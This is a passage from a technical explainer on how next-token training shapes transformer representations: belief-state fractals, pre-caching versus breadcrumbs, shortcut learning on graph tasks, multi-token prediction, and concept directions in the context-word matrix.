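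The theory also shows why prediction is often harder than generation. A process with only a few hidden states can have a very large number of belief states, because an observer can assign many different probabilities to those few states. Even a model that had learned the rules of the process perfectly would have to work out from each new context which state the process is probably in.

Board games such as Othello are a special case because the moves so far determine the board, leaving no uncertainty about the current state. If the training games consist of random legal moves, the board determines the probabilities of all future moves, so it takes the place of the belief state. This is a reason to expect Othello-GPT to represent the board. An optimal predictor must also distinguish between boards that allow the same next moves if the probabilities of later moves differ.

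### A fractal in the residual stream

Shai and colleagues tested the idea on Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. In their version, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. Then, with probability 0.85, it emits the token that matches the resulting state. It emits each of the other two tokens with probability 0.075.

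A belief about three states is a set of three probabilities that sum to one, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre gives all three states equal probability. When the observer sees an A, the update formula maps the whole triangle to a smaller, distorted copy shifted towards the A corner. B and C do the same towards their own corners. Long sequences apply these three maps repeatedly, so the set of all reachable beliefs is a fractal, made up of smaller, distorted copies of itself.

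This makes for an unusually specific prediction, because nobody would expect an arbitrary network to contain this shape by accident. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers, one attention head per layer and a 64-dimensional residual stream to predict the next token of Mess3 sequences. The model saw only the letters, in contexts of up to ten tokens. The researchers then ran it on all possible inputs, recorded the final residual stream *a* for each, and calculated the correct belief state *b* from the update formula. Finally, they used ordinary linear regression to find the matrix *W* and offset *c* that minimised

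$$\sum_i \lVert b_i - (W a_i + c) \rVert^2$$

When they plotted the points *Wa* + *c*, the fractal appeared, with each context close to its correct place.

A regression from 64 dimensions to two can partly produce the shape it was fitted to, so the researchers ran controls. In one, they shuffled the belief states among the contexts, which kept the overall fractal as the target but destroyed the link between each context and its belief. The regression then mapped every context to the centre of the triangle. When they fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%, the error was about the same as for the full fit. When they repeated the analysis at several points in training, the fractal emerged gradually and the regression error fell along with the model's loss, so neither the architecture nor the random starting weights can explain the result.

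Mess3 has one serious weakness as a test, which is that its next-token probabilities and its beliefs carry the same information, as in the two-state example. With the numbers above, the probability of A is 0.114 + 0.659 times the belief in the A state. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that no linear probe can tell the two apart in this process. A model that computed nothing beyond its next prediction could therefore show the same fractal. The result is still evidence about the form in which the model stores the information, because a softmax needs the logarithms of the probabilities, and a model could have stored only those.

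### Telling apart states with the same next-token prediction

Shai and colleagues therefore tested a second process, RRXOR, which repeats a cycle of three bits. The first two are random, and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but the third depends on both. The process has five hidden states and 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same next-token prediction.

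The regression failed on every individual layer, including the final one, but worked when the researchers joined the activations from all layers into one long vector. Distances between the model's representations of pairs of belief states closely followed the distances between the true belief states (*R*² = 0.95), but followed the distances between next-token predictions much less closely (*R*² = 0.31). The model represented some belief states differently even though predicting the next token did not require distinguishing them.

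Compared with the fractal, this is much better evidence that next-token training produces more than the next prediction. It fits the theory that the final layer lacks the full belief state because it only has to produce scores for the next token. Attention gives later positions access to the earlier layers, so those layers can keep a distinction that the final layer has lost. But joining the layers also gives the regression at least four times as many inputs, which makes a good fit easier, and Shai and colleagues describe a shuffling test only for Mess3.

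For both processes, the experiment shows that the information is present in the activations and regularly arranged. Shai and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, and they say they have not shown that the model uses the beliefs or carries out Bayesian updates.

### How attention constrains the update

The update formula is recursive, since each belief state depends on the one before it. A transformer layer processes all positions in parallel, so one layer of attention can't apply the formula token by token. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out what a small transformer does instead. They trained single-layer models on many versions of Mess3 and examined the residual stream after attention and again after the MLP.

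After attention, the activations formed a fractal, but not the one that the update formula predicts. It closely matched the result of a simpler calculation, in which each token contributes separately:

$$r_t = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{t} \big[ \Pr(S_t \mid x_s) - \pi \big]$$

Here π is the belief before any evidence and $S_t$ is the current hidden state. The bracket is the change from π if the observer had seen only token $x_s$. Attention can compute such a sum because it adds value vectors from earlier positions with suitable weights.

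The formula also predicts how much weight each earlier token should get. Suppose Mess3 moves to each of the other two states with probability *q*. Any excess belief in a state is then multiplied by 1 − 3*q* at each step, because the process may have changed state. A token *n* places back should therefore get a weight proportional to (1 − 3*q*)ⁿ. For *q* = 0.15, the factor is 0.55, so a token's influence nearly halves with every step. Piotrowski and colleagues found this pattern in the trained model's attention, almost regardless of which letters were at those positions. The value vectors for A, B and C pointed towards the three corners of a triangle.

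Adding corrections counts the evidence too heavily when tokens agree. In the earlier two-state example, the simple sum gives a belief of 0.805 in the first state after "0, 0", while the exact answer is 0.746. After a long run of zeros, the sum approaches 0.977, while the exact belief approaches only 0.761. In the trained models, the MLP, which works on each position separately, corrected this kind of error by stretching and compressing the intermediate pattern into one very close to the true fractal.

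The theory also predicted that a single attention head would fail when *q* is greater than 1/3, a result that is harder to explain otherwise. In that range, the factor 1 − 3*q* is negative, so a token's influence changes sign with each step. At *q* = 0.5, for example, the process always leaves its current state, so evidence for state A now is evidence against A one step later. A single head should be unable to reproduce these sign changes because attention weights cannot be negative. Models with one head did learn a distorted triangle and predicted worse. A model with two heads, whose value vectors pointed in opposite directions, recovered the correct geometry.

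These results show in detail how a network can approximate the recursive update with its components. But the simple sum closely matched the activations after attention only when each state emitted its own letter with a probability between about 0.2 and 0.6, with deviations growing gradually outside that range. The theory also predicted the wrong sign for the token embeddings at the first two positions. Piotrowski and colleagues do not fully explain what the MLP computes, and they leave open why gradient descent finds this solution.

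### The form and the place of the information

The argument from optimal prediction shows what information a perfect predictor needs, but not that the predictor must represent it as belief states or in a form a linear probe can read. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand. It solves RRXOR perfectly but does not represent the belief geometry linearly. The architecture or the training process must therefore explain why trained models do represent it linearly.

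The argument also does little to establish where the information has to be. In the example with the delayed letter, a transformer can predict perfectly without carrying anything forward. When the model reaches the blank, an attention head copies the letter from two positions before the token to be predicted. The vector that the model uses to predict the blank can therefore be identical after A and after B.

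*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) makes this point formally. It defines a "belief state" as any summary of the past that is as good as the whole past for predicting the future. It proves that, for some sequences, there can be a perfect next-token predictor whose output layer receives no belief state. Training the model to predict several tokens at once does not remove the problem, because in the delayed-letter example we could put in more blanks than the model has to predict.

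Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that ordinary training puts no pressure on a transformer to compress its history, because attention can look up old tokens whenever they become useful. They propose an additional training task in which a small network receives the transformer's final vector at one position, together with the next token, and predicts the transformer's final vector at the following position. If both this task and next-token prediction succeed perfectly, the vector must be a full summary of the past, because one can decode a token from it, update it with that token and repeat until the sequence ends. They found that the extra task gave more compact representations and better results on tasks that require planning.

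Neither result contradicts the experiments with Mess3 and RRXOR. The theorem is about what a perfect predictor could do, and building the summary may still be easier for a trained network. But the theorem does rule out the claim that belief states must appear. The input tokens already hold all the information, so optimality alone can't explain why a model would compute the summary in advance. A better explanation would have to include the limited number of layers at each position, which can make it worthwhile to compute something early for later use (pre-caching).

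A belief state can also be too large for a model to store in full. For example, a belief state over all possible Othello boards would need vastly more numbers than the 512 in Othello-GPT's residual stream, so the model must compress it. If the process consists of independent parts, the model can save a great deal of space by tracking them separately, as *Transformers learn factored representations* describes. For ordinary English, nobody can write down the hidden states. Any source of text can be described as a hidden Markov model if we allow infinitely many states and rules that change over time, but researchers can't use such a description to compute anything they could compare with activations.

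### Models that fall short of the optimum

Trained models only approximate the perfect prediction that the theory describes. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with one layer and one head on a three-state process and compared it with the best linear predictor that uses only the last eight tokens. The two had almost the same weights. The transformer's attention collected the recent tokens, and its output layer applied a fixed linear rule to them. This is close to the account of Piotrowski and colleagues, because weights that shrink by a constant factor with each token further back also amount to a short window in practice. The two studies differ mainly in how much correction they find after the attention step.

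Pretrained language models are a harder test because they must infer the process from the prompt before they can track its state. Balcells and colleagues gave six open language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters 20,000-letter sequences generated by 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed and so unlikely to have appeared in the training data. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the belief states from the activations with a best *R*² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the process and the language model. For two of the four families of processes, the activations revealed more about the belief states than the true next-token probabilities could.

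Qwen3.5-9B, the model that Balcells and colleagues studied most closely, typically predicted about as accurately as an ideal observer who remembers only the last three to five tokens. Its activations seemed to hold more information than its outputs used, since simple readouts trained on them often predicted the sequence better than the model did. The probe results do not rule out that the model uses only a short window of recent tokens, because a belief calculated from a few tokens can be very close to one calculated from all of them. The researchers compared the activations with those from sequences in which each token depends on only one previous token, which rules out a one-token window but not one of four or five.

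Dai and colleagues conclude from their tests that pretrained models use such windows and do not perform step-by-step Bayesian inference, even where it would lower the loss. They also found that probes could read the belief well in the first few layers of Qwen-3-1.7B, on a process with slow changes and noisy tokens. But replacing the entire activation at the last position with one from another sequence did not steer the prediction, probably because later layers can gather the evidence again from earlier positions. In OLMo-2-1B, which predicted these sequences poorly, the beliefs were also readable, but the same replacement failed at every layer.

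Interventions in later layers do change predictions. When Balcells and colleagues changed the part of the activation that encodes the belief at the last ten positions, the models' predictions shifted towards those implied by the new belief. Inserting random beliefs did not have this effect. This shows that the models use something in that part of the activation, but changing a belief can also change the next-token probabilities that follow from it. They therefore also changed beliefs in ways that leave those probabilities the same. The change could be read from later layers, but it remains unresolved whether it influences predictions further ahead, which is the question that matters most to the argument about the distant future.

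All these sequences are strings of arbitrary letters. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) tried to get closer to real language by hiding a known variable in model-generated documents. While Gemma-2-2B wrote ordinary documents, Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated sparse autoencoder directions. The active direction changed about every twenty tokens, always to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer from scratch, giving it only the text.

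A probe recovered the correct beliefs about the hidden variable with an *R*² of 0.49, and its best guess at the active direction was right 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer. A model can reach most of that *R*² without knowing how the variable moves. A second model, trained on text in which the variable jumped at random to any of the other seven directions, reached 0.41 on the same documents, because twenty tokens are often enough to identify a direction without knowing the previous one. Only the remaining 0.08 suggests that the first model had learned the ring. Jerpelea found clearer evidence in the average activation for each of the eight directions, measured before the variable's first change to exclude traces of earlier directions. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight points on a ring, the true order fitted the first model's averages best but ranked near the middle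 for the second model.

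## How does training build features that the next token does not need?

A perfect predictor may have to keep information that becomes useful only many tokens later, but this doesn't explain how a trained model learns to store it. Training only changes the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss on the current batch of text, so if a feature appears in a trained model, some part of the loss gradient must have helped produce it. Rofin and colleagues worked out which parts of the gradient can produce such features.

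They call a feature NTP-useless at a given position if the immediate next token can be predicted optimally without computing it, and NTP-useful otherwise. The same feature can be useless at one word and useful at the next. In "The senators from the United States were late", the number of the subject is useless at "United", where the next word is "States", but useful at "States", where the next word is the plural verb "were".

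### Three routes for the gradient

In direct learning, the training signal for the residual stream *r* at position *i* and layer *k* comes from the prediction made at *i* itself. At "United", for example, this signal reinforces any feature that helps predict "States".

Pre-caching works through attention. If a head at "States" reads the vector at "United" when the model predicts "were", the loss on "were" sends a gradient back through that head. This gradient pushes the weights to make the subject's number available at "United".

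Circuit sharing does not involve *r*. In "The senators were late", the subject's grammatical number helps predict the next word, "were", so the weights learn to compute it at "senators". Because all positions share the same weights, the model may also compute it at "United".

A stop-gradient separates the three. It treats *r* as a constant when the gradient is calculated backwards through the network, and leaves the forward run unchanged. Let $g_j$ be the gradient of the loss on the prediction made at position *j*, and let $\tilde{g}_j$ be the same gradient with *r* held constant. Then

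$$\text{direct} = g_i - \tilde{g}_i$$

$$\text{pre-cached} = \sum_{j > i} \left( g_j - \tilde{g}_j \right)$$

$$\text{shared} = \sum_{j} \tilde{g}_j$$

Holding *r* constant removes the paths that run through it, so $g_j - \tilde{g}_j$ is the part of the gradient that passed through *r*. Predictions made before position *i* cannot depend on *r*, so their two gradients are equal. If we add the three lines, the terms with *r* held constant cancel and leave the ordinary gradient, $\sum_j g_j$, so the split is exact. But the shared part is just what is left over, and much of it may have nothing to do with the feature.

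To find out how much each part contributed to a feature, Rofin and colleagues train a model and fit a linear probe, which gives the feature's direction *w*. They then train the model again from the same random starting weights, with the data in the same order. At each step of the second run, they measure how far the feature is from its final value:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\left( w \cdot r_{\theta} - w \cdot r_{\theta^*} \right)^2$$

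Here θ denotes the current weights and θ* the final ones. The influence of a gradient component *G* is the dot product of *G* with the gradient of *R*. If the influence is positive, a training step along that component brings the feature closer to its final value. A component's total influence is the sum over all steps. The method requires two complete training runs, which would take too much compute for a large language model.

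### A task that needs preparation

Another way to test a route is to block it and see what the model fails to learn. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) introduced myopic training, which blocks every gradient from the loss at one position to the activations at earlier positions. Attention heads can still read the earlier positions, but training no longer adjusts the activations there to make them more useful to later positions. Rofin and colleagues add untied training, which removes circuit sharing by using one set of weights up to a chosen position and another set after it.

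They tried both on a small task called Conditioned Majority. Each sequence starts with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of A, B and C. Each of the next ten is the token that most often followed an A in the first ten, or any of the tied tokens if there is a tie. If a sequence starts "C A B B A C A B C C", B follows A twice and C follows A once, so the second half is all Bs, even though C is the most common token in the first half.

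The natural solution needs two attention layers. A head that collects the tokens that followed an A must identify their positions, but the initial vector for a B contains no information about the token before it. A head in the first layer therefore has to attend to the previous position and record whether it holds an A. A head in the second layer can then attend to the marked positions and find the most common token among them.

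In the first half, this mark is useless for predicting the next token, because that token is random. It isn't needed in the second half either, because the model can repeat the answer once it has appeared. Direct learning therefore never reinforces the mark, so circuit sharing cannot spread it. The only training signal that reinforces it comes from the first prediction of the answer and passes back through the second layer's attention to the earlier positions, and myopic training blocks that signal.

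The results fit this account. Models with ordinary training got the first token of the answer right 99% of the time with shared weights and 100% without. Myopic models got it right 76% of the time in both versions, which is still well above chance, probably because ties are common and rough cues often lead to an acceptable answer. In a simpler task, where the answer is the most common token so far and one attention layer is enough, myopic models scored 100% with shared weights and 96% without.

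The attribution results for Conditioned Majority are less consistent. Pre-caching clearly produced the mark in the untied model, but the ordinary model showed no clear pattern. Rofin and colleagues suspect that the ordinary model learned a less robust shortcut.

### Why Othello-GPT's board is readable but fragile

The same analysis helps reconcile two findings about models trained on Othello. Linear probes can read the board from the activations, but Vafa and colleagues found that such models tend to distinguish poorly between boards that allow the same next moves. Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on about five million random games. They counted an occupied square as NTP-useful if flipping its disc would change the set of legal moves, and NTP-useless otherwise. Probes read the useful squares more accurately than the useless ones at every layer, and the gap grew with depth.

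The table gives 95% confidence intervals for each component's total influence. The units are arbitrary, so only the signs and relative sizes matter.

| Component | Squares that affect the legal moves | Other occupied squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

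Direct influence is positive for the squares that affect the legal moves and indistinguishable from zero for the others. Sharing is positive for both, which makes sense because a square that does not affect the legal moves in one game can affect them in another, and the same weights track it in both. Pre-caching is clearly positive only for the squares that do not affect the next move. Those squares may matter several moves later, when the model can use attention to retrieve their state.

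If two boards differ in one disc and allow the same moves, that disc is by definition NTP-useless. The model still learns to represent it, but from a weaker total training signal and with no detectable help from the immediate prediction. This explains why probes recover such discs better than chance but less reliably than other discs. The gap is widest in the deepest layers, which may partly explain why models fine-tuned from these representations confuse boards with the same legal moves.

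Results from myopic training support the claim that pre-caching matters in the Othello model. The myopic model trained less stably than the ordinary model and never performed as well, and probes recovered much less of the board state from it.

The intervals come from a single training run, 16 central squares and every fourth move, and the results varied a lot from one point in the game to another. Flipping one disc at a time is an imperfect test of usefulness. If a move is legal along two lines, it stays legal when a disc on either line is flipped, so both discs count as useless even though a predictor must use at least one of them. This error would give the "useless" group some direct influence. The researchers found none, so the error is unlikely to have produced the result.

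### How much ordinary text depends on preparation

Rofin and colleagues next trained small four-layer models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The myopic models ended with a loss of 3.29 nats per token, which is the uncertainty of choosing among about 27 equally likely tokens. Ordinary training ended with a loss of 2.53, which corresponds to about 13 tokens.

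Probes for parts of speech and grammatical roles did about as well on the myopic models as on the ordinary ones. In the ordinary models, the direct influence on these features was much larger than the pre-cached influence, as one would expect if grammar usually helps predict the next word. The exception was a feature for how far through the original story a token comes. In the two middle layers, pre-caching contributed more to this feature than direct learning did, though the influence of pre-caching started only partway through training. The researchers don't identify the features responsible for most of the difference in loss.

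Wu and colleagues had found a much smaller difference. They trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on 64-token web passages and got a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the reduction in loss that came from context, although no position had been trained to prepare anything for later ones.

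The two results are hard to reconcile, especially because Wu and colleagues found that the gap grew with model size. They continued training Pythia models with both methods, and the gap widened from 70 million parameters up to 2.8 billion. If that pattern held, the tiny story models should have had a small gap. But the two experiments used different data, and the story models trained for only 1,000 steps, so part of their gap may reflect slower learning. The Pythia models also started from weights that ordinary training had already shaped, which complicates that result.

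### Do models prepare for later tokens or leave useful traces?

Earlier work had shown that probes can partly predict tokens beyond the next one from a model's current activations. Wu and colleagues distinguish two explanations, pre-caching and "breadcrumbs". Breadcrumbs are features that help most with the current prediction and also happen to help with later ones. The two explanations differ only in which gradients produced the features, so neither requires any intention on the model's part.

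Pre-caching can happen. Wu and colleagues designed a task in which the model receives a random number $x_n$ at each step. Usually it has to return that number, but with probability *p* it has to return the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers. A small model can't accurately compute ten sines at once. It can far more easily compute one sine at each position and add them up later, even though the sine of the current number never affects the current answer.

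Two-layer transformers with ordinary training learned to store the sine of the current number. Linear probes could read it after the first layer. They could not have computed it from the number itself, because a number and its sine are almost perfectly uncorrelated in this set-up. Even at *p* = 0.01, when about 90% of the stored sines are never needed, the ordinary model had a normalised error of 0.096. The myopic model's error was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero.

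For GPT-2, the evidence points more towards breadcrumbs. The gap in loss is small, and Wu and colleagues also trained a second model only to make the current prediction, using the ordinary model's past activations. Its loss was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so the ordinary model evidently gives up very little accuracy on the current token to prepare for later ones.

Rofin and colleagues looked for pre-caching in Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google with about two billion parameters. They could not retrain it, so they deleted features one at a time from a finished model and compared the immediate effect with the later effects. If $d_j$ is the change in the model's prediction of token *j* after a deletion at position *i*, the ratio is

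$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j > i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

A high *Q* means the feature matters mostly for later tokens. Under some simplifying assumptions, including that the model predicts its data perfectly, *Q* approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence near the final weights, but not over the whole history of training.

The researchers calculated *Q* for 14,565 sparse autoencoder features from one layer. Features tied to code, mathematics and text structure were more common at both extremes of *Q*. The feature with the highest value, about 13,700, was for class and method definitions in programs, and the one with the lowest, 0.002, was for web code that refers to scripts and stylesheets. When the researchers amplified features with high *Q*, the model wrote more code and punctuation. They suggest that pre-caching helps with tasks that require something like formal computation, such as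 parsing a program.

This is plausible, but some of the extreme values may come from how *Q* is calculated. In code, the next token is often almost certain, so deleting a feature can barely change that prediction. The denominator is then close to zero and *Q* becomes very large, whatever the feature is for. The labels are also rough, because one language model described the features and another sorted the descriptions.

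The most direct test of the two explanations compares *Q* with look-ahead. Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps on Gemma's activations to predict tokens up to five places ahead, then measured how closely each feature's direction lined up with the directions the maps rely on. At every distance, features with higher *Q* tended to line up less closely, whereas they should have lined up best if preparation were behind look-ahead. The researchers call this "strong evidence" for breadcrumbs.

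This result is good evidence that the upcoming words a linear map can predict from this layer come mainly from features that also serve the next token, but much weaker evidence that the model does little preparation. In Conditioned Majority, the mark for a preceding A exists only because of pre-caching, yet on its own it doesn't help a linear map predict the answer. It becomes useful only when attention combines it with the tokens at other positions. A feature that helps the model keep track of nested brackets could be similar. A few features could also encode plans for particular words, even if the correlation over thousands of features is negative.

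### Shortcuts that remove the signal

Training favours pre-caching only when a later prediction stays difficult unless an earlier position does some of the computation. If the model learns an easier way to make the later prediction, the gradient that favours preparation disappears. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) presents a task in which this happens.

The prompt describes a graph in which several paths lead outwards from a central start node. It lists the connections in random order, then names the start node and a goal at the end of one path. The model has to write out the path from start to goal. Only the first step is a real choice, and an easy way to make it is to trace the path backwards from the goal.

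During training, however, the model receives the correct earlier nodes as input when it predicts each node, a practice called teacher forcing. After the first step, every node has just one connection leading onwards. To predict the third node, the model can look up the second node in the list and copy the node it leads to, without using any information about the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer.

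Once the model has learned this trick, its loss on the later nodes is close to zero, so they send almost no gradient back to the start of the answer. The model then has to learn the route from the loss on the first node alone. This is very hard, because its choice of first node doesn't improve until it traces every step back from the goal correctly. If there are *c* candidate operations for each of *l* steps, only one of the $c^l$ combinations may work, and the almost-correct ones do no better than guessing.

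The researchers tested a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba. The models fitted 200,000 training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they found the right path about as often as if they had picked one at random. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models almost always followed that path to its end, even when it didn't lead to the goal. But when the models had to write the path backwards, from the goal to the start, even those trained from scratch learned the task. The architectures could therefore represent the solution, and could learn it in reverse order.

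This is consistent with the argument that a perfect next-token predictor needs information about the distant future. A perfect predictor would choose the right first node, but training on this task does not produce one, even though its loss would be lower. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also attributes the failure to optimisation, because the failure persists with plenty of data.

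It is unclear how far the result applies to language. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, shows that models of the same general type can solve the task after changes to the training set-up. The paper attributes the task's difficulty to its minimal design, which leaves no smaller subtasks to learn first. In an online *FAQ* about the original paper, Nagarajan accepts that the dramatic failure requires paths that do not branch, unlike those in language, and expects that mixing paths of different lengths would solve the problem. Ordinary text has dependencies of every length, so a model can learn short ones before long ones. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that current language models can't plan. Nagarajan still worries that shortcuts may use up training signal that could have taught the model something more general.

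### What changes when a model predicts several tokens at once

*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) proposes changing the order of the training tokens as one remedy. Bachmann and Nagarajan tried another, replacing the correct answer in the input with identical dummy tokens so that the model had to work out the whole path from the graph alone. This was so hard that on most graphs the models could not fit even the training data. On some of the easier graphs, they also solved new examples, including the difficult first step. In one case where the researchers tracked accuracy at each node, it rose earlier for nodes nearer the goal, which suggests that the model had learned to work backwards.

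Multi-token prediction is a gentler change. The model still sees the real text, but several output heads predict the next *k* tokens from each position. The loss at position *i* becomes

$$L_i = -\frac{1}{k} \sum_{m=1}^{k} \ln p_m(x_{i+m} \mid x_1, \dots, x_i)$$

With *k* = 1, multi-token prediction is ordinary next-token prediction. With *k* = 2, a feature that helps only with the token after next receives a direct signal at position *i*, so it no longer depends on pre-caching or sharing. The second head must also predict its token without seeing the one in between, which removes the shortcut in the path task. Developers have used multi-token prediction in large models such as DeepSeek-V3, so a recent base model may not have been trained on the next token alone.

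Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, tested this on graphs with two paths of five nodes each. Models trained to predict only the next token stayed at 50% accuracy no matter how much data they received. Models trained to predict one extra token reached 100% with half a million examples. The extra prediction heads were used only in training, and the models still wrote their answers one token at a time.

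Removing the shortcut explains only part of the benefit of multi-token training. Huang and colleagues also tested trees that branch at every step, where the previous node does not determine the next one. Next-token training began to work on these trees and improved with more data, but multi-token training still did better in most settings. Multi-token training also helped on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which a model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Accuracy rose from 10% with next-token training to 87% when the model was trained to predict seven tokens. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, accuracy rose only from 60% to 65%.

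Huang and colleagues explain this with a simplified two-layer model that has to find the middle node of a three-node path. The second token ahead is the goal, which is already in the prompt. The head that predicts this token reads the first layer's output, so the first layer gets its own training signal to attend to the goal. The second layer then only has to find the node that leads there. With next-token training, each layer's training signal depends on the other layer, which makes both steps hard to learn. The proof covers only the simplified model, but they found similar attention patterns in a standard eight-layer transformer on larger graphs.

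Training a model to predict more than one token ahead also changes how it arranges its representations. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained models to find routes on random graphs and street networks. They compared pairs of contexts that had different next tokens but the same token two steps ahead. With next-token training, the final activations of such pairs were hardly more similar than those of random pairs. The difference in cosine similarity was 0.027 on random graphs and −0.005 on street networks. With two-token training, the difference rose to 0.210 and 0.214.

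Some of this merging is harmful. Zhong and colleagues trained a tiny linear model on just two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. Next-token training taught the model only the steps it had seen. Two-token training also strengthened a step from A to D, which never occurs in the data, because D leads to E just as C does. Two contexts should share a belief state only if they give the same predictions for the whole future, and sharing one token two steps ahead is a much looser condition.

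Zhong and colleagues therefore add another loss, which trains the model's forecasts of its own later activations to match the actual ones. Teoh and colleagues propose an extra training task based on a similar idea. Each token is only one sample of what could have come next, whereas the model's next activation determines the probabilities of every possible token after that. Both methods train the model to get the intermediate states right as well as the tokens that follow them.

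## Why do concepts take the form of directions and separate subspaces?

Researchers often find that a language model represents a concept as a single direction and keeps unrelated concepts in separate groups of dimensions, even though it could store the difference between animals and vehicles in any tangled pattern that its later layers can decode. Part of the reason is that the model's last operation scores each token by taking the dot product of the final context vector and a vector for that token. If many contexts call for animal words, a simple way to raise all those words' scores at once is to give their vectors a shared component and add the same component to the vectors for those contexts.

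### Concepts in a table of contexts and next words

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, worked out which shared components training should produce. They start from a matrix *S* with one row for each of the *V* words in the vocabulary and one column for each context. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows the context in the training data, and 0 if it never does. They then subtract each column's mean:

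$$\tilde{S} = \left(I - \tfrac{1}{V}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right) S$$

The subtraction loses nothing that matters, because adding the same amount to every word's score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Singular value decomposition then writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

$$\tilde{S} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

Pattern *k* assigns a number to every word (in $u_k$) and every context (in $v_k$). The singular value $\sigma_k$ measures how large the pattern is. Zhao and Thrampoulidis call each pattern a concept.

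Suppose the vocabulary is "cat", "dog", "car" and "bus". The contexts "She fed the" and "The vet examined the" allow only "cat" and "dog", while "He parked the" and "The mechanic repaired the" allow only "car" and "bus". Every column has a mean of 0.5, so

$$\tilde{S} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

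This matrix has one non-zero singular value, 2, and its word vector is (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5). The signs separate animals from vehicles, though nobody supplied either label. The theory predicts that in a well-trained model, the token vectors for "cat" and "dog" point in the opposite direction from those for "car" and "bus". It also predicts that each context's vector lines up with the vectors of the words that context allows.

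Nothing in this data distinguishes "cat" from "dog", so they get the same vector. If we add, for each of the four words, a context that allows only that word, the singular value for animals against vehicles rises to √5 (about 2.24), and two more singular values appear, both equal to 1. Their directions are at right angles to the original one and capture the differences between "cat" and "dog" and between "car" and "bus".

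The sizes of the singular values also predict the order in which the model learns the patterns. If training starts from small weights and uses a squared-error loss, each pattern stays close to zero and then grows quite suddenly, at a time proportional to 1/σ. In the example, the model would learn to tell animals from vehicles in a little under half the time it needs to tell cats from dogs. Zhao and Thrampoulidis have not proved this for the cross-entropy loss, but they saw the same order when they trained a two-layer transformer on sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". The model separated animals from plants by the 20th pass through the data and learned finer classes, such as things that live in water, between the 40th and the 200th.

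In the matrix, a word that follows a context half the time counts the same as one that follows it once in a thousand times. Frequency can be left out because a softmax gives a word zero probability only if its score is infinitely far below the others. Training therefore keeps enlarging the part of the scores that separates possible words from impossible ones, while the part that fits the frequencies of the possible words stays finite, so the growing part eventually dominates.

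Real models don't train for that long. The theory also assumes that vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, which is not true of current language models. Zhao and Thrampoulidis suspect that a smaller model keeps only the largest patterns, and a preliminary experiment with the squared-error loss supports this.

In real text, most single patterns have no recognisable meaning. Zhao and Thrampoulidis took 10,000 short contexts and 1,000 words from each of two collections, TinyStories and a set of Wikipedia articles, and grouped the words by their signs on the five to seven largest patterns. Some of the groups were past-tense verbs, proper names, months and numbers. But five signs give 32 possible groups, and the researchers looked through them for coherent ones and report that only some are. This is good evidence that the table of contexts and next words contains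 grammatical categories, but much weaker evidence that a concept people have a name for has its own direction.

### When no two contexts share a next word

"She fed the" and "The vet examined the" have similar vectors because the same words can follow them. But in real text, long contexts almost never recur, so most columns of the matrix contain a single 1. If every context in the example allowed only one word, and each word had the same number of contexts, the three remaining singular values would be equal, and the difference between animals and vehicles would no longer stand out from the other differences between words.

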